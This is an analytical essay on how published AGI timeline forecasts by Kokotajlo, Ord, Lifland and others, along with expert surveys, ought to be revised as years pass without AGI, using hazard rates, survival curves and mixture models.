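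Such a forecaster might still expect AGI soon. Suppose the original forecast was 65% for the coming year, 20% for the year after and 15% for later or never. After one year without AGI, the probability of AGI in the second year rises to 57%. A second year without AGI would leave only the possibilities that originally had 15%.

The forecaster can update before the year is over. Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher should arrive before TED-AI, so their absence in mid-2027 would count against a forecast of AGI by the end of that year. Another measurement like METR's would also help, because these forecasts require AI to speed up research more and more as the year goes on.

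AI companies don't release their most advanced models immediately, so outsiders may not know straight away that AGI exists. If the news took three months to come out, a year without an announcement would only rule out an arrival in the first nine months. With a constant hazard rate, the factor of almost three would then fall to 2.2. A three-month delay makes no practical difference to a forecaster who expects to wait decades.

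### Why a year of restraint counts for less

Non-arrival tells us about difficulty only if people are trying. If the hazard rate is proportional to effort, a year with a fraction f of normal effort counts as f years. In the worked example it multiplies the odds of fast against slow by e^(-0.09f). For the forecaster with a 65% chance at full effort, the probability of no AGI becomes 0.35^f:

| Effort during the year | Odds of fast against slow in the worked example | Chance of AGI in the 65% forecast | Factor on later dates if it doesn't arrive |
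|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | × 0.91 | 65% | 2.9 |
| Half | × 0.96 | 41% | 1.7 |
| None | × 1 | 0% | 1 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Until August 2026, the project's supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they settled on forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. So if governments halted AI development for all of 2027, AGI's absence that year would not count against the project's forecast. Someone who wants the actual chance of AGI in 2027 also has to estimate the chance of such a halt.

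A partial slowdown excuses a missed forecast only to the extent that it reduces progress. Halting all AI research for six weeks would lower the 65% to about 60%. If a single company delayed training its next model for six weeks while its rivals carried on, the effect would be much smaller, so the delay would do little to excuse a forecaster who had expected AGI that year.

It helps to estimate the effect of a pause before anyone knows how the forecast turned out. Otherwise a forecaster can explain away any number of years without AGI by pointing to some company that held back.

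The decision to pause may also be evidence for the fast hypothesis, since a company has more reason to stop if its researchers see dangerous abilities approaching. A pause caused by a shortage of money would not favour that hypothesis.

Developers may later make up for lost time. Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, told Wiblin that one risk is a build-up of computing power during the moratorium. If developers then used all of it at once, the first year afterwards could contain more than a normal year's effort. Failing to reach AGI in that year would count for more than usual, and would provide some of the evidence that was missing from the pause.

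## What happens to published AGI forecasts if the years keep passing?

When a forecaster publishes a full probability distribution, anyone can work out what that forecaster should believe in 2030 or 2035 if AGI hasn't arrived and nothing else has changed. The calculation removes the probability assigned to the years that have passed and rescales the rest to 100%.

### Reading the yearly chance from a forecast

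In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for TED-AI, which has to match top human experts, into US presidential terms. Kokotajlo gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. If TED-AI hasn't arrived when a term begins, the chance that it arrives during that term is the term's original probability divided by the total probability remaining. For the next term, that is 35 / 72, or 49%.

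The periods differ in length, because less than three years of the current term remained. To compare them, we can convert each to an average hazard rate:

average hazard rate = ln(S at the start / S at the end) / years between

| Period | Probability seen from March 2026 | Chance if TED-AI hasn't come before | Average yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 0.12 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 0.17 |
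| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 0.11 |
| January 2037 to about 2051 | 14% | 58% | 0.06 |
| Later or never | 10% | | |

The last two rows use Kokotajlo's 10% probability that TED-AI is more than 25 years away. The yearly chance rises into the early 2030s and then falls to about half its starting level.

Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AGI was 2028, but the hazard rate, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year if it hasn't already, was still rising then. This is true of any smooth forecast with a peak in the future. The probability of arrival around time t, as estimated today, is proportional to h(t)S(t), where h is the hazard rate and S is the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t. At the peak, this product is momentarily level while S is falling, so h must be rising. Someone who reaches the end of the most likely year without AGI should therefore usually expect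 the chance of AGI in the next year to be at least as high as it was for the year just ended.

Other forecasts from the same group have a similar shape. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. These probabilities imply an average hazard rate of 0.07 per year up to mid-2027, 0.12 over the next five years and 0.03 from then until 2085.

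In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave the same milestone, an Automated Coder, a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If it hasn't arrived by January 2030, his forecast implies a 50% chance that it will in the next five years, and the average hazard rate drops from 0.27 to 0.14 per year. His model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. Those figures would imply about a two-thirds chance over the same five years.

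When a forecaster is unsure how hard AGI is, a mixture produces a rise followed by a fall if AGI needs several steps or inputs are growing quickly. The fall could also come from an expected slowdown in computing power, as in Patel's argument about the 2030s. These explanations can't be distinguished by the shape of the curve.

In the newest forecast, from November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which implies three to eight times the hazard rate in the first row of the table. That range fixes only one point on each forecaster's survival curve, so we can't infer from it what they should believe in 2030. But they could say in advance how much of their revision they would keep if they reached January 2028 without TED-AI. If a forecaster added probability to the period before 2028 and shrank all later dates in proportion, they would return to exactly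 what the old forecast implied for that date. If the evidence of faster progress also made 2028 and 2029 more likely relative to the 2040s, they would keep some of the revision.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He would find it surprising but not shocking if 2028 also ended without anything close to one, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If that means a 45% chance for 2027 and a 20% chance that none arrives by the end of 2028, then the chance for 2028, given none in 2027, is 35 / 55, or about 64%. On that reading, if 2027 passes without one, he should be more worried at the start of 2028 than he was a year earlier.

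### Three forecasts in 2030 and 2035

Ord's own forecast, which is for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, with about a one-in-five chance in the first five years. Its average hazard rate is 0.04 for the first three years, about 0.06 from then until 2038, and 0.02 for the rest of the 100 years. Ord calls this having "broad timelines" and thinks most people should have something similar, because well-informed experts still disagree and many are very unsure.

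The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey gives a longer forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100, as judged by most of the panel. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8, to account for the 20% chance of "after 2100 or never", gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is then about 2057, seven years later than the survey's 2050.

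The 20% also affects the yearly chance of AGI. With it included, the hazard rate is 0.017 until 2039, 0.026 until 2050, 0.027 until 2065 and 0.020 until 2100. Without it, the rate would climb without limit as 2100 approached, just as a searcher who is certain the letter is in the desk becomes certain to find it in the last drawer.

Simple mixtures can reproduce these forecasts:

| Forecast | Fast component | Slow component |
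|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 65%; two steps, each with a hazard rate of 0.45 | 35%; hazard rate of 0.05 |
| Ord | 60%; two steps, each with a hazard rate of 0.22 | 40%; hazard rate of 0.014 |
| Median expert | None needed | 100%; hazard rate of 0.022 |

The first mixture comes within one percentage point of Kokotajlo's probability for each term, and the second comes within one point of Ord's figures. The fast components need two steps because a constant rate would make the yearly chance fall from the start. A single constant rate comes within five points of all the experts' figures. Neither Kokotajlo nor Ord described his beliefs this way, and other components could fit as well. "Fast" and "slow" are also relative labels, since the average wait is 20 years in Kokotajlo's slow component and 9 years in Ord's fast one.

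The next table assumes that each forecaster learns nothing between now and then except that the milestone hasn't arrived. The first two rows come from the mixtures, and the third from the experts' own figures:

| Forecast | Median now | Median if still waiting at the start of 2030 | Median if still waiting at the start of 2035 | Chance within the next five years: now, 2030, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
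| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Early 2031 | 2034 | 2044 | 50%, 53%, 36% |
| Ord | 2038 | 2040 | 2050 | 21%, 29%, 27% |
| Median expert | 2057 | 2059 | 2062 | 8%, 8%, 9% |

Reaching 2030 without AGI would change little. Kokotajlo's median would be about four and a half years away, compared with five in March 2026, and the chance of TED-AI within five years would be slightly higher. Waiting from 2030 to 2035 would then push his median back by ten years. If his fast component were right, TED-AI should have arrived in those years, so that component's weight would fall from 52% to 21%. Ord's fast component would still have 42% of the weight in 2035, so his five-year forecast would barely change. For the experts, 2035 is early in the expected wait, so reaching it without AGI would provide little new information.

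Ord's suggestion of mixing different experts' forecasts can also be applied to these three, if we ignore the differences between their milestones. Someone who starts with equal weights would have 25% on Kokotajlo's forecast, 36% on Ord's and 39% on the median expert's at the start of 2030, and 16%, 35% and 49% by 2035. Nearly nine years without AGI would favour the median expert's forecast over Kokotajlo's by only three to one. That is real evidence against Kokotajlo's March forecast, but it wouldn't show that the forecast had been unreasonable.

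### Why the median date recedes

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years, and it doesn't arrive. The other 90% was spread over later dates and "never". The new median splits that 90% in half, so it falls at the date by which the original forecast gave AGI a 55% chance of arriving. The old median was the date for 50%. The shift covers five percentage points of the original forecast, half of what the forecaster had put on the five years that passed.

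For any forecast, the number of years the median moves depends on how thinly the forecaster spread probability beyond the old median. The worked example gave AGI a 42% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. If those years pass without it, the median moves 21 percentage points (half of the 42) further along the original distribution. Nearly all of those points come from the slow component, where they are spread over more than a century.

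In continuous time the rule becomes a speed. If m is the median date for someone still waiting at time t, then S(m) = S(t) / 2. Differentiating both sides gives

dm/dt = h(t) / h(m)

The median forecast date moves later at a rate equal to today's yearly chance of AGI divided by the yearly chance at the median. If the hazard rate is constant, the two chances are equal, so the median moves back one year per year and AGI always seems equally far off. If the yearly chance is higher at the median than it is today, the median moves back less than one year per year, and the wait gets shorter. In the worked example, the yearly chance is 4.4% at the start and 0.85% at the median, so each year without AGI initially pushes the median back by about five years.

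| Years without AGI | Further median wait, worked example | Further median wait, gamma prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 years | 23 years |
| 10 | 85 years | 35 years |
| 20 | 128 years | 46 years |
| 50 | 237 years | 80 years |
| 70 | None | 102 years |

In the worked example, there is no median arrival date after about 70 years without AGI, because "never" has passed 50%. In year 69 the median is nearly 600 years away, because reaching one half takes almost all of the slow component's remaining probability. At that stage, the probability of AGI within the next 20 or 50 years is more informative, and it changes smoothly.

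The gamma prior is the continuous alternative to the three components with the same initial yearly chance. For any gamma prior, the further median wait after t years is

(b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1)

With a = 0.92 and b = 20.9, the median remaining wait after t years is 1.12(b + t), so each year without AGI adds about 1.1 years to it. Once t is much larger than b, the median remaining wait is roughly proportional to the time already waited. It stays finite because this prior assigns no probability to AGI never arriving.

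Because dm/dt can't be negative, waiting alone can never make a median date earlier. When a median does move earlier, something else must have outweighed the effect of waiting. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast for automating remote work had moved later while Erdil's had moved earlier. Waiting could explain some of Kokotajlo's change but none of Erdil's.

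### Does a receding forecast show an error?

Forecasters look bad when they keep postponing a date. Ord points out that most people treat a named year as the time when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expected such complaints about *AI 2027* because many news outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. Yet in March 2026 Kokotajlo gave TED-AI only a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, the year he considered most likely, so by his own estimate that year would probably end without it.

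To see whether postponement is a mistake, we need to separate two quantities. One is the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, say year 30 of the worked example. The forecaster starts at 48.4%. There is a 4.2% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, which would raise this to 100%, and a 95.8% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 46.1%. The average of the two outcomes is

0.042 × 100% + 0.958 × 46.1% = 48.4%

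Any coherent forecaster's expected revision to their probability is zero, whatever evidence they expect to see. If they expected next year's probability to be lower, they would already have a reason to lower today's.

The other quantity is the median date given that AGI hasn't arrived yet. It leaves out the cases in which AGI did arrive, which would otherwise offset the movement, so it should move later unless other evidence pushes it earlier. The public sees the same one-sided selection, because nobody would ask a forecaster for a new date if AGI had arrived.

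Revisions can average zero even if most of them are downward. In the example, the forecaster expects to revise downward 24 years out of 25. A good forecaster can therefore make a long run of small downward revisions, as long as they had given a sudden arrival a realistic chance.

It does rule out revisions that the forecaster could have predicted. Mowshowitz thinks many people broke this rule in November, when they brought their forecasts forward in response to METR's report on Anthropic. In his view, they were correcting an earlier failure to listen to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal progress, and should have made much of the change months earlier.

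The same reasoning applies to mistakes in a forecaster's own model. When *AI 2027* came out, the model behind it gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs. He suspected that unknown errors had made the date too early and chose 2030 instead. According to the AI Futures Project, the improved model of December 2025 moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it better modelled how AI speeds up AI research, and less because of new evidence about AI. Lifland then made a similar adjustment to the new model's date, from late 2030 to mid-2032, though he trusted this model more. If corrections have usually moved a forecast later, the forecaster should allow for further corrections in advance.

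### Telling a coherent retreat from an evasive one

The halving rule gives a quick check on whether waiting alone can explain why a forecast moved later. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. If both dates were medians, waiting alone could explain the change only if Moravec had originally thought AGI twice as likely to arrive between 1988 and 1999 as between 2010 and 2040. That would be a strange belief for someone who based his forecast on when computers would match the brain's processing power, so he must have had another reason to change it. Because he gave only single years, nobody can check how much of the old forecast remained in the new one.

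Kokotajlo's record is easier to examine. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his medians for AGI, by which it means TED-AI, along with Lifland's:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Late 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
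| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

(The 2018 figure is a rough reconstruction from his 30% probability of human-level AI by 2040.)

From January 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. By the halving rule, a year without AGI could explain that shift only if he had thought AGI twice as likely to arrive in 2025 as in the three and a half years from mid-2027, which he obviously hadn't. He gave other reasons, which readers can judge separately, including an argument about the gap between benchmark scores and useful ability. He found that argument convincing partly because gains from larger training runs had seemed to slow. His forecast also moved earlier again during 2026 as progress sped up, and a forecaster who was merely protecting a failed prediction would have had little reason to commit to nearer dates.

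The probability a forecaster gives for a fixed date is more revealing than the median. In November 2020 Kokotajlo put about 50% on AI reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, and in January 2026 he put about 50% on AGI by the end of 2030. These are different events, but his view of 2030 changed little over those five years, which a reader who looked only at his move away from 2027 would miss.

Several newspapers made the delay look larger than it was by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median from the new one. One reader who commented on the December model saw a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and lost some trust in the forecasters. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years since the scenario appeared. A fair comparison uses the same milestone and the same statistic, and a forecaster who changes either without saying so can make a forecast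 seem to have moved when it hasn't, or hide that it has.

Confidence in an AGI forecast should usually fall as the predicted date moves later. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average, but that if AGI came to look further away, "we might become less confident". The distribution of possible arrival dates has a long right tail, and computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly further into the future, so the same uncertainty about how much progress AGI needs covers more years.

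In the mixture fitted to Kokotajlo's March forecast, the range of likely dates widens as years pass without TED-AI. In March 2026, the middle half of the probability covered about seven and a half years, from late 2028 to 2036. If TED-AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, the middle half covers nearly twelve years, and if it still hasn't arrived by 2035, it covers twenty. A forecaster who moves the date ten years later but keeps the same narrow range around it needs new evidence to justify that confidence, because the old forecast implies a wider range.

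Wide ranges create a different problem, because almost any outcome fits them. The same commenter asked whether the new model was now impossible to test before 2031, and wanted smaller predictions with names attached. The AI Futures Project partly does this by grading *AI 2027* in public. In August it judged that progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It also reported misses, including that it saw no sign that the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted. Such checks can provide evidence against a forecast years before its main date.

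A very confident forecast is easier to test. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the remaining 5% is divided between later dates and "never". If 2031 begins without such AI, each of those possibilities becomes twenty times more probable, so a 1% chance of "never" becomes 20%.

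Suppose that a forecaster in this position says in 2031 that the AI will almost certainly arrive by the end of 2033. Without new evidence, this is coherent only if the forecaster had assigned 95% of the leftover 5% to those three years, and so was 99.75% sure in 2025 that the AI would arrive by the end of 2033. Few people who say "almost certainly" mean anything that strong, so the new date would probably be an attempt to keep the old confidence after the forecast failed.
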